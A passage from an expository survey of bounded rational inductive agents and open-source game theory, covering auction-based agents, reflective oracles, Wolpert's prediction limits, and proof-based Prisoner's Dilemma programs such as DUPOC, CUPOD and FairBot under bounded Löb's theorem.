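**No overestimation.** The agent's estimates e_t don't exceed its rewards r_t on average in the long run. More exactly, for every ε > 0, the average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds is below ε for all large enough T.

**Coverage** requires that if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, its record falls towards minus infinity over those rounds. The agent can therefore keep rejecting these higher promises only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the results keep falling short of its promises.

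Neither condition constrains the agent much on its own. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, and if it always estimates 1, it never has to test anything. Together, the conditions require the agent to estimate as much reward for itself as any reliable hypothesis predicts, and then to obtain that reward.

The promises also prevent unfair comparisons. Suppose each round offers several numbers and pays the agent the one it picks. An agent that followed whichever rule had earned the most might test "take the highest" only in rounds with small numbers and a worse rule in rounds with large ones, which would make the worse rule look better. A promise is specific to the round, so "take the highest" can promise the highest number on offer in that round, which is exactly what it earns.

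### Building such an agent with an auction

The paper constructs an agent whose hypotheses bid for control. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and it bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, which can be 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it always gets another chance, but the average allowance per round shrinks to zero. A hypothesis that keeps its promises doesn't lose money and can eventually afford to bid them in full, while one that promises too much runs out of money and has to wait for its allowance to build up. If the first hypothesis on the list loses everything in round n,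 it takes until about round 1.8n to save up 0.6 again. The third takes until about round 220n.

The main theorems are:

1. **Such agents can be computed.** If each hypothesis takes time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs only slightly more, g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.
2. **The extra time is necessary.** Suppose that an agent ran within the hypotheses' own time bound. Another hypothesis could then work out the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise 1. The agent would never test it. (This assumes infinitely many rounds with at least two options and an estimate below 1.)
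3. **Guarantees are worth having.** If in every round some option that is easy to identify guarantees a reward of at least L_t, where L_t is easy to compute, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L_t in the limit.
4. **Unpredictable payoffs count at their average.** Suppose an option's payoffs look random with mean μ_t, in the sense that nobody with the agent's computing power can pick out in advance a series of rounds where they average something else. Then the agent's average reward is at least the average of μ_t in the limit.
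5. **Two such agents can settle on many outcomes.** In a repeated game they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player strictly more than the player could guarantee with a single fixed action. In the limit, neither gets less than that guaranteed amount.

The last theorem allows lasting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the agents care only about the current round, but it doesn't predict cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, it also allows both players to defect in 99% of rounds and both to cooperate in the other 1%, which gives each an average of 1.02, just above the guaranteed 1. The proof also relies on convenient timing, with the agents coordinating so that whenever one tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting, the other defects too. The test therefore never exploits a cooperator, and the agent doesn't receive the reward the hypothesis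 promised.

### A remote digit of pi or a sure 0.6

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the googolth binary digit of pi. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose it if it is 1. This advice is useless to an agent that can't do the calculation. If the agent can't predict the digit better than a coin toss, the sensible choice seems to be 0.6.

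To apply the theory, we can turn this problem into a series of choices. In round t, one option gives a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, and the other gives 0.6. The digit's position passes a googol in round 333. We assume that these digits average 1/2 and that the agent can't predict them, though nobody has proved this.

The hypothesis "take 0.6 and promise 0.6" always yields the reward it promises, so its record is 0 however often the agent tests it. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least 0.6 in the limit. The digits give a reward of only 1/2 on average, so the agent must take the 0.6 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

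Another hypothesis might be "take the digit and promise 1". Its record falls by 1/2 per test on average, to about −50 after 100 tests, which justifies the agent in rejecting it. The agent must never stop testing it, but the tests must become rare enough not to affect the average.

If the sure payment is 0.4 instead, the record of "take the digit and promise 0.49" rises by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same reasoning applies to any higher promise below 1/2, such as 0.499, so the agent's average reward must approach at least 1/2. It therefore learns to take the digit.

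The agent doesn't start out believing that the digits are random. If a hypothesis within the time bound could predict them, it could promise 1 when the digit was 1 and 0.6 otherwise. Those promises would always be kept, so the agent would have to do as well.

### The adversarial offer again

In a series of Simplified Adversarial Offers, following the hypothesis "take Safe and promise 1/2" always yields the promised reward. The agent's average reward must therefore be at least 1/2 in the limit. Since Bet gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent takes Safe in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. When the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends Bet and promises 1, the reward always falls short of the promise by 1.

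The contradiction depended on what Bet would have paid in rounds when the agent took Safe. No account includes that number, so the contradiction no longer arises. The same approach works for a repeated five-and-ten problem. If we rescale ten dollars to a reward of 1, "take the 10 and promise 1" is always right, and no argument about what the agent provably does can lower its record.

Many theories of learning do use the rewards of untaken options. Their goal is low regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what a better choice would have earned. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic agent always has a regret of at least 1/2 per round. Random choices can reduce regret, but the paper gives an example where low regret is a bad aim. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. An agent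 that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 1/4, while one that always takes option 1 has a regret of 1/4 but earns 3/4.

### No advice on a single decision

The theory doesn't determine how to make a one-time choice between the googolth digit and 0.6. Its guarantees all concern averages in the limit, so an agent could take the digit for the first million rounds and still meet the theory's requirements. The paper acknowledges that the theory doesn't specify how best to use ten hours of computing time or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and maintains that no theory could do so for every problem.

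A choice can also belong to more than one series. A person who faces a strange one-off choice can treat it as one of many choices about unknown digits or as one of many offers from strangers, and these classifications may lead to different decisions. The theory allows hypotheses to classify rounds in any way and tests them by whether their promises are kept, so it can't tell the person which classification to use before there are results.

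### Judging the program instead of the act

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's bounded optimality moves the choice from the agent to its designer. Roughly as *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* describes it, a program that the machine can run within its limits is boundedly optimal if no other such program does better.

This gives an immediate answer for the Simplified Adversarial Offer, even for a single round. A program that takes Safe earns 1/2 and a program that takes Bet earns 0, so the first is better. There is no contradiction because the designer compares two programs, each facing an offer that depends on its own behaviour, and never has to consider what either program would have earned if it had chosen the other action.

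The googolth digit is a harder case. For that one choice, the possible programs include "take the digit", which is optimal if the digit is 1, and "take 0.6", which is optimal otherwise. As with the programs that print "yes" and "no", nobody knows which is right. The designer can avoid this problem by judging programs on their average performance over many digits, but then has to choose which digits to average over.

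Finding an optimal program is also hard in general, whereas the auction is a specific construction. If the environment contains predictions about the designer, the designer faces the original paradox.

### Restoring consistency by randomising

An ordinary oracle doesn't remove the paradox, because an agent with an oracle for the halting problem can predict programs that don't use an oracle, but not other agents with the same oracle. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting hierarchy, in which each kind of machine can answer questions about the kinds below it but not about its own kind.

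Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle. A machine can ask the oracle whether another machine's probability of giving some output is above a certain threshold. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability exactly equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

Suppose an agent facing the Simplified Adversarial Offer asks an oracle whether Bet pays more than 1/2 on average, then takes Bet if the answer is yes and Safe otherwise. Let q be the probability of a yes. If the offer runs a separate copy of the agent to set the payoff, Bet pays 1 − q on average.

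- If q is below 1/2, Bet pays more than 1/2, so the oracle must always answer yes, and q is 1.
- If q is above 1/2, Bet pays less than 1/2, so the oracle must always answer no, and q is 0.
- If q is 1/2, both options pay 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. Game theory treats rock-paper-scissors the same way, with players choosing each move with probability 1/3 to avoid being predictable.

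The result is consistent, but the agent earns only 1/2 on average, the same as a program that always takes Safe. A program that took Bet with probability 1/4 would earn 9/16 on average, because it would get 1/2 from Safe three quarters of the time and an average of 3/4 from Bet the rest of the time. A designer who could give programs private randomness would prefer that program.

Reflective oracles also don't model a bounded agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents using them need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. The oracles help explain how agents could predict each other consistently, but an agent with a fixed number of computation steps can't use them.

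### Devices that predict each other

Some limits on prediction hold no matter how the predictor works. Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) represents a predictor as two functions of the history of the universe. One gives the predictor's setup, including the question it has to answer, and the other gives its answer, yes or no. The predictor infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "does the quantity have this value?"

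Every device fails to infer something. For example, no setup lets a device correctly answer whether its own answer will be "no". If it answers "yes", its answer isn't "no", and if it answers "no", its answer is "no", so it is wrong either way. The Simplified Adversarial Offer defines a payoff using the same kind of self-reference.

Wolpert also proves that two devices can't infer each other if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose two such devices, Alice and Bob, could infer each other. We could then set Alice up to say whether Bob answers "yes", and Bob to say whether Alice answers "no". If both are right, Alice's answer must match Bob's, and Bob's must be the opposite of Alice's, which is impossible.

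This would hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. Giving a device the correct answer in advance doesn't help, because the guarantee concerns what the device concludes after reading that answer. But the theorem only rules out both devices being certain to be right under every pair of setups. Alice may infer Bob if Bob doesn't infer Alice, and both may usually be right. The theorem also doesn't cover devices whose setups constrain each other, although Wolpert shows that no two devices can infer each other in a stronger sense, where each can also control the other's setup.

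### Agents that do not know their own code

People have never seen anything like their own source code, and many programs have no access to theirs. *Three questions about source code uncertainty*, a forum discussion, asks whether this uncertainty is logical or of some other kind. The replies disagree. One says that someone with a complete scan of their brain would have the code and lack only its consequences, which is logical uncertainty, whereas someone without the scan doesn't know which program they are. Another adds that even perfect reasoning about past behaviour would leave many candidate programs, because programs that have behaved the same so far may differ in new situations.

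The proof-based models as they stand don't cover an agent in this position, because both the proof search and the rule for playing chicken need specific source code to prove things about. The agent could assign probabilities to several candidate programs, but it could still run into the five-and-ten problem within each one.

Bounded rational inductive agents fit this case much better, because their definition mentions only options, estimates, rewards and hypotheses. An agent can learn to take Safe without knowing that Bet's payoff depends on its code, or that it has any code. Bounded optimality doesn't require self-knowledge either, since the designer compares the programs. Wolpert's limits also apply, because his proofs don't assume that a device can refer to itself.

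## Letting agents read each other's code

An agent that reads another program's code can base its action on what it finds. If the other program does the same, each action may depend on the other, and the two can reach outcomes unavailable to players who can't see any code.

The usual test case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

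| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. If a player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first player's average payoff is 3q − p. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both defect and get 0, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

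In the open-source version, each player submits a program that reads the other program's text and chooses the player's action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea in 2004, although *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits it to a 1988 paper by Howard.

Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, because each ignores the other's source code and so neither player can gain by submitting a program that cooperates. To do better, a program has to use the other's code. It can compare that code with its own, run it, or search for a proof about what the other program does.

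### Comparing the texts

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot:

```
1  read the other program's text
2  if it is identical to this program's text, cooperate
3  otherwise, defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 2. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 0, so this is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot also needs very little computation, since the comparison takes one pass through the text.

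Tennenholtz used the same trick to prove a "folk theorem", which says roughly that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. Here a player can guarantee 0 by defecting. Suppose both players submit the same program, which makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate half the time if the two texts match, and defects otherwise. Player 1 gets 0.5 on average and player 2 gets 2.5. Player 1 can't gain by switching programs, because the other program would then defect and player 1 would get at most 0. So program equilibrium makes cooperation possible, but we can't use it to predict whether the players will cooperate or how they will divide the gains.

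CliqueBot is fragile because it reacts to another program's text rather than its behaviour. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an added comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Making CliqueBot cooperate with every program that behaves like it would not be a workable repair, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can recognise all of those programs.

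### Running the other program

A program could instead run its opponent, see what it does and copy that. It would then respond the same way to programs that behave alike, however they are written. But if both players submit such a program, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on forever, so neither acts.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless regress by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking:

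```
1  read the other program's text
2  with probability ε, cooperate and stop
3  otherwise, run the other program on this program's text and copy its action
```

This is the ε-grounded FairBot. When two of them meet, every chain of nested runs eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright. Each program further up the chain copies this action, so both players always cooperate, even if ε is tiny.

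The expected length of a chain is easy to calculate. The first run always happens, and each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the expected number of runs is

$$1 + (1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

All runs but the first are nested, so each player has 1/ε − 1 nested runs on average. With ε = 0.01, the average is 99, and about one chain in 150 has 500 or more. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticizes these long run times. They could be much longer if each program has to interpret the next one's code instead of running it directly on the machine. If each layer of interpretation slows everything inside it by a factor of c, the expected total time is infinite once c(1 − ε) reaches 1.

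A larger ε shortens the chains but makes the program easier to exploit. Suppose that one player keeps the ε-grounded FairBot and the other switches to a program that cooperates against it with probability p. FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a fresh run of the new program, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The player who switched gets an average of

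$$3\,[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p] - p = 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)p.$$

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with p and reaches its maximum of 2 at p = 1, so switching brings no gain. At exactly 2/3 the player gets 2 whatever p is. Above 2/3, a program that always defects gets 3ε, which is more than 2. Cooperation is therefore stable for any ε above 0 and up to 2/3. (The limit depends on the payoffs. With the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of the language-model experiments, it is 1/3.)

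Within that range, a small ε is safer. Against a program that always defects, FairBot's average payoff is −ε, so it loses an average of 0.01 with ε = 0.01 and 0.5 with ε = 0.5. FairBot also depends on its opponent halting within a reasonable time, because it has to wait for the simulated run to finish. And it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) covers ways to avoid this.

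Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The deepest run corresponds to the first round and each run above it to a later round. He uses the same construction to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, asked whether simulation can sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Oesterheld's programs can't, even with two players. With three, a program that simulates has to run both of the others, so each run leads to 2 − 2ε new runs on average. If ε = 0.01, the twentieth level of nesting would contain about 860,000 runs on average, and the process has only about a 1% chance of ever stopping. Cooper and colleagues propose more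 general programs, which have their own folk theorem if all the programs share a source of random numbers. They also show that without a shared source, simulation can't match what Tennenholtz achieved by comparing texts.

### Searching for a proof

A program that looks for a proof about its opponent doesn't have to run it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this approach for agents with no limit on their searches. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give two versions for bounded agents, where k is the longest proof allowed, measured in characters. DUPOC stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

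```
1  read the other program's text
2  search for a proof, of at most k characters, that it cooperates with this program
3  if there is one, cooperate; otherwise, defect
```

CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses the two actions:

```
1  read the other program's text
2  search for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against this program
3  if there is one, defect; otherwise, cooperate
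```

(Critch's earlier paper calls the first program FairBot, but it involves no simulation.)

If the proof system is sound, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate with it. Similarly, CUPOD defects only after proving that the other program will defect, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

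The limit on proof length can decide the outcome. Suppose CUPOD plays with k = 10 against a program whose whole code is "defect". It is true and easy to prove that this program defects, but 10 characters aren't enough even to state the claim. CUPOD finds no proof, cooperates and gets −1. With k = 10^9, the proof fits easily, since a billion characters would fill about 200,000 pages and Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out the proof by hand. CUPOD then defects and gets 0.

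### Why two DUPOCs cooperate

When DUPOC plays against a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first. It seems that such a proof would have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. An endless proof would not fit any budget, so both programs would seemingly defect.

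Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members to predict the outcome after around five minutes of discussion in small groups, and about 95% predicted defection.

The explanation is a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Write □ₙS for "S has a proof of at most n characters", and ⊢ for "the system proves". Let p(k) be a claim about the number k. The theorem says that

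$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k > k_1 \; \big(\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k)\big), \ \text{ then } \ \vdash \forall k > k_2 \; p(k)$$

for some threshold k₂. In other words, suppose the system can prove that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system proves p(k) itself for all large k.

The limit on proof length, f(k), must eventually exceed every constant multiple of log k. Critch and colleagues write that it must exceed some positive multiple, which is too weak. Any proof about k has to contain k, which takes about log k characters. If f(k) were a small enough fraction of log k, no proof would fit, and the first half of the theorem would hold trivially even for false claims. Their applications meet the stronger condition because they use f(k) = k or k/2.

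For two DUPOCs, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)":

1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC's search finds it and DUPOC cooperates, so p(k) is true. The system can prove this for every k just from DUPOC's code.
2. By the theorem, with f(k) = k, the system proves "p(k) is true for every k above k₂".
3. That proof has some fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k, so for large k the result fits within the budget.
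4. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

To avoid the endless chain, the theorem's proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a short proof, both programs cooperate." Here "short" means well within the budget.

1. Suppose that Ψ has a short proof. The system can check that proof line by line and so prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
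2. That proof fits the budget, so both programs find it and cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if Ψ has a short proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ claims, so they are a proof of Ψ.
4. This proof is short, so by step 1 there is also a proof that both programs cooperate.

The people who predicted defection were right that the endless chain can't be a proof. They overlooked a finite proof that refers to itself.

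Step 1 works only if checking a proof inside the system doesn't take too much space. Critch and colleagues assume that the space needed to check an n-character proof is at most a fixed multiple of n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their own system, a degree-16 polynomial in n. The weaker bound is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs that are far shorter than k.

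Two DUPOCs form a program equilibrium. Each gets 2, and a player could get 3 only by defecting while a DUPOC cooperates, which can't happen.

The same argument shows that two CUPODs with large budgets defect. If "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)" has a proof within the budget, CUPOD finds it and defects, which makes the claim true. For large k, the system therefore proves the claim, and both programs defect and get 0. This happens even though CUPOD seems the more generous program, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With a budget of 10, both programs would find no proof, cooperate and get 2 each.

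Critch and colleagues suggest that companies and other institutions about to open their workings to each other should first move from a CUPOD-like policy ("we cooperate unless we know you won't") to a DUPOC-like one ("we cooperate once we know you will"). This is an analogy, since institutions don't search for formal proofs, but there is a real danger in relying on the other side's ignorance.

Nobody seems to know how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and refers to a "repaired" version of the argument for bounded cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, but it too shows only that a threshold exists.

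### Programs that are not copies

CliqueBot could only cooperate with an exact copy. The argument for DUPOC requires only that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so the two texts don't have to match. Critch proves a general version for pairs of programs that may have different authors, languages and budgets. Each program's limit on proof length has to grow with the length of its opponent's text, because a proof about a long program has to describe that program.

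Critch and colleagues extend the result to programs that act at random. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large budgets and q of at least 1/2, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent.

DUPOC can even cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, if it looks for a proof that FairBot is certain to cooperate. If DUPOC finds such a proof, it cooperates, so FairBot cooperates whether it acts outright or copies DUPOC. FairBot is therefore certain to cooperate if there is a short enough proof that it will, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The drawback is that FairBot usually has to run DUPOC's entire proof search to find out what to copy. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*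 (Oesterheld, 2022) studies such mixed pairs.

DUPOC defects against CliqueBot, because CliqueBot defects against it. It also defects against a program that would have cooperated if the program's code is too tangled for DUPOC to prove that within its budget. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives other programmers an incentive to write code that is easy to reason about.

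### DUPOC against CUPOD

If DUPOC meets CUPOD and both have the same budget k, Löb's theorem doesn't determine the outcome. CUPOD cooperates only if its search fails, so DUPOC would have to prove that the search fails, and that proof may exceed its budget. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when k is large.

They considered an argument from symmetry, but it has a gap. CUPOD is DUPOC with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so their actions should be opposite when they meet. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to defect while CUPOD cooperates, as conjectured. However, swapping the words in the programs doesn't swap them in the proof system. If the system represents "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, a proof about one action might be shorter than the matching proof about the other. One program's search could then succeed within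 the budget while the other's failed.

Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in November 2026 by designing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom saying that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without saying which. The argument then goes like this:

1. Take any proof in the system and swap the two symbols throughout. Every step is still valid, and the length is the same, because each symbol counts as one. So a claim has a proof within a given budget exactly when the swapped claim does.
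2. Swapping the actions in DUPOC's text gives CUPOD's text. The system needs a special way of naming programs here, so that swapping the symbols in DUPOC's name gives CUPOD's name.
3. When the two programs meet, DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. These claims are mirror images, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. A sound system rules this out, since DUPOC would have proved something false.
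5. Both searches therefore fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

For every k, DUPOC defects against CUPOD and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1. CUPOD has DUPOC's full source code, but no proof that DUPOC defects fits within k symbols.

| Programs with equal budgets | Payoffs with k = 10 | Payoffs with large k |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
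| DUPOC and CUPOD | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

The argument requires DUPOC and CUPOD to have equal budgets. If DUPOC's search fails, a CUPOD with an exponentially larger budget can write out the whole failed search as a proof that DUPOC defects, and CUPOD then defects too. The result also applies only to the symmetric system. The outcome is probably the same in a system that treats the actions differently, but this argument doesn't prove it.

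Duclaux and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Lean checks every step regardless of who wrote it, so a sceptical reader mainly has to confirm that ten definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, mean what they should. (The work also relies on an existing library of formal logic.)

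### A program that always defects by accident

The same paper corrects a 2022 example from Critch and colleagues. DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection", searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program defects". It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues asked what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, marked the question as easy, and answered that both cooperate.

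That answer seems obvious, because the other program never defects. But with a large budget, DIMCID defects against every program:

1. Suppose "DIMCID defects" has a proof that leaves a little room in the budget.
2. An "if" statement is true when its first part is false, so a few more symbols turn this into a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the other program defects".
3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects.
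4. So "DIMCID defects" is true if it has a short enough proof. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it has one for large k.

This argument doesn't depend on the other program. As in the five-and-ten problem, a true but useless "if" statement determines the action. The mistake happens to help DIMCID against the program that always cooperates, where it gets 3, but against DUPOC it leads to mutual defection.

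The mirror-image program, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates", behaves much better. Two copies cooperate when their budgets are large. Soundness also protects each from exploitation, because if such a program cooperates, the statement it proved is true, so the other program cooperates too.

### What the searches would cost

The main practical objection to DUPOC is that its search takes exponential time. Critch and colleagues' code tries every string of characters in order and checks whether it is a proof. With 100 possible characters, there are about 10^20 strings of at most 10 characters, and checking them all at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years, even though 10 characters are too few to prove anything. Limiting the length of a proof therefore does little to limit the search time. Oesterheld has argued that simulation is more efficient.

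Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs start with the known proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, they find it in a fraction of a second. More generally, programs could use existing theorem provers' methods for finding promising proofs quickly. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs could cooperate this way on an ordinary computer.

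This reply is convincing for programs written with each other in mind. It is weaker for an unfamiliar opponent, because nobody may have prepared a proof that it cooperates, although its programmer could supply one. It doesn't help when no such proof exists. Against a program that always defects, for example, DUPOC as written has to try every string up to its length limit before it defects. A designer could limit the number of strings instead of their length, but would then need a version of Löb's theorem for that limit.

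Duclaux and colleagues prove what each program would do without running the searches, which they call finite but impractical. Their proofs settle the theory, but don't show that a working DUPOC is practical.

Cooper and colleagues also warn that if the opponent is something like a large neural network, it may be hard or even impossible to prove anything about its output. An agent can still simulate such a program if it has the resources to run it.

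## When an agent must know that another search found nothing

DUPOC defects against a program that always defects, because its search for a proof of cooperation runs out. As Critch and colleagues note, an agent still acts when its reasoning reaches no conclusion, even if it only delays. To predict what such an agent will do, a reader must establish that its search found nothing. People can often do this easily, since a sound system has no proofs of false statements, but another program with the same budget may be unable to.

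If a statement φ has no proof within a budget of k symbols, it doesn't follow that the system refutes φ, because φ may be independent or have only longer proofs. But the system can prove that φ has no proof that short by checking every string of up to k symbols and confirming that none proves φ. The length of this exhaustive proof grows exponentially with k, so it is useless to a program that can write only k symbols.

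### A failure that costs more than the search

There may be a shorter proof than the full list, but it doesn't always fit the budget. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, here playing against a copy of itself:

```
1  search for a proof, of at most k symbols, that this program defects against its copy
2  if there is one, cooperate; otherwise, defect
```

AntiBot works like the earlier program that prints 1 if it finds a proof that it prints 0. If AntiBot found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, so a sound system has no such proof within the budget. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.

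Suppose that whenever a search of budget k fails, the system can prove, in at most k symbols, what the program does as a result. Then "AntiBot defects" would have a proof of at most k symbols, which is impossible.

Like the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, this argument constructs one contrived program, so it doesn't show whether the failed searches of less contrived programs fit the budget.

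### Cooperating with everyone except CUPOD

CupodTrollBot, also from Duclaux and colleagues, is a more ordinary case:

```
1  read the other program's text
2  search for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it is identical to CUPOD's text
3  if there is one, defect; otherwise, cooperate
```

When CupodTrollBot plays DUPOC, the two texts in line 2 differ, so a sound system cannot prove that they are identical. CupodTrollBot therefore cooperates, whatever k is. If DUPOC can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates within its own budget of k symbols, it cooperates too, and both get 2. If the proof doesn't fit, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

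It may seem that DUPOC only has to prove that its own text isn't CUPOD's, which takes a few lines. But an inconsistent system would prove that the texts differ and also that they are identical, and CupodTrollBot would find the second proof. DUPOC has to rule that out. Write Con(n) for the statement "the system has no proof of a contradiction of at most n symbols". What DUPOC needs is almost exactly Con(k):

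- **From the failed search to consistency.** If the system had a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more symbols would turn it into a proof that the texts are identical, since everything follows from a contradiction. The search would then succeed. So a proof that the search fails is nearly a proof of Con(n) for some n just below k.
- **From consistency to the failed search.** A proof that the texts are identical, together with the short proof that they differ, would be a contradiction slightly longer than k. So a proof of Con(n) for some n just above k shows that the search fails.

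The first of these arguments works for any search whose target statement is much shorter than the budget. Proving that such a search failed therefore always involves proving that the system has no short contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check a version of the argument in which the extra lines add only about (log k)² symbols.

The difficulty comes from CupodTrollBot's proof search. If CupodTrollBot instead compared the two texts character by character, as CliqueBot does, DUPOC could write out the comparison as a proof, and for large k both would cooperate.

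### How long a proof of consistency has to be

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that Con(n) holds for every n. It can prove Con(n) for each particular n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews what logicians know about the length of the shortest such proof:

| Proofs of Con(n) within the system itself | Length |
|---|---|
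| Lower bound (Harvey Friedman, 1979) | at least n^ε, for some ε above 0 |
| Lower bound with the C-rule | at least about n/(log n)² |
| Upper bound for Peano Arithmetic and ZF | at most polynomial in n |
| Upper bound with the C-rule, for suitable systems with finitely many axioms | at most proportional to n |

(The C-rule lets a proof name an object once it has shown that such an object exists, which saves repeating the description.)

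The lower bounds use a sentence similar to AntiBot: "this sentence has no proof of at most m symbols". If it had such a proof, the system could check the proof, conclude that the sentence is false, and so contradict itself. The sentence is therefore true, and it follows from Con(n), where n allows for the length of the checking. A very short proof of Con(n) would then give a proof of the sentence of at most m symbols, which cannot exist.

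The strength of the bound depends on how much computation checking takes. With the degree-16 polynomial that Duclaux and colleagues prove for their system, n is about m^16, so the lower bound is only about n^(1/16). For n = 10^32, that is roughly 100 symbols, ignoring constant factors.

The upper bounds come from an argument that doesn't list all the candidate proofs. The usual way to prove a system consistent is to define truth for its sentences, then show that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. A system can't define truth for all of its own sentences, but it can for those of limited complexity, and a proof of at most n symbols contains no others. Pudlák showed in the 1980s that this argument has polynomial length.

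None of this settles the game between DUPOC and CupodTrollBot. DUPOC needs a proof of Con(k) in about k symbols. The lower bounds allow a proof that short, but the upper bounds don't guarantee one, since even 10k symbols would be too many. The answer may also depend on details such as how the system counts symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no solution.

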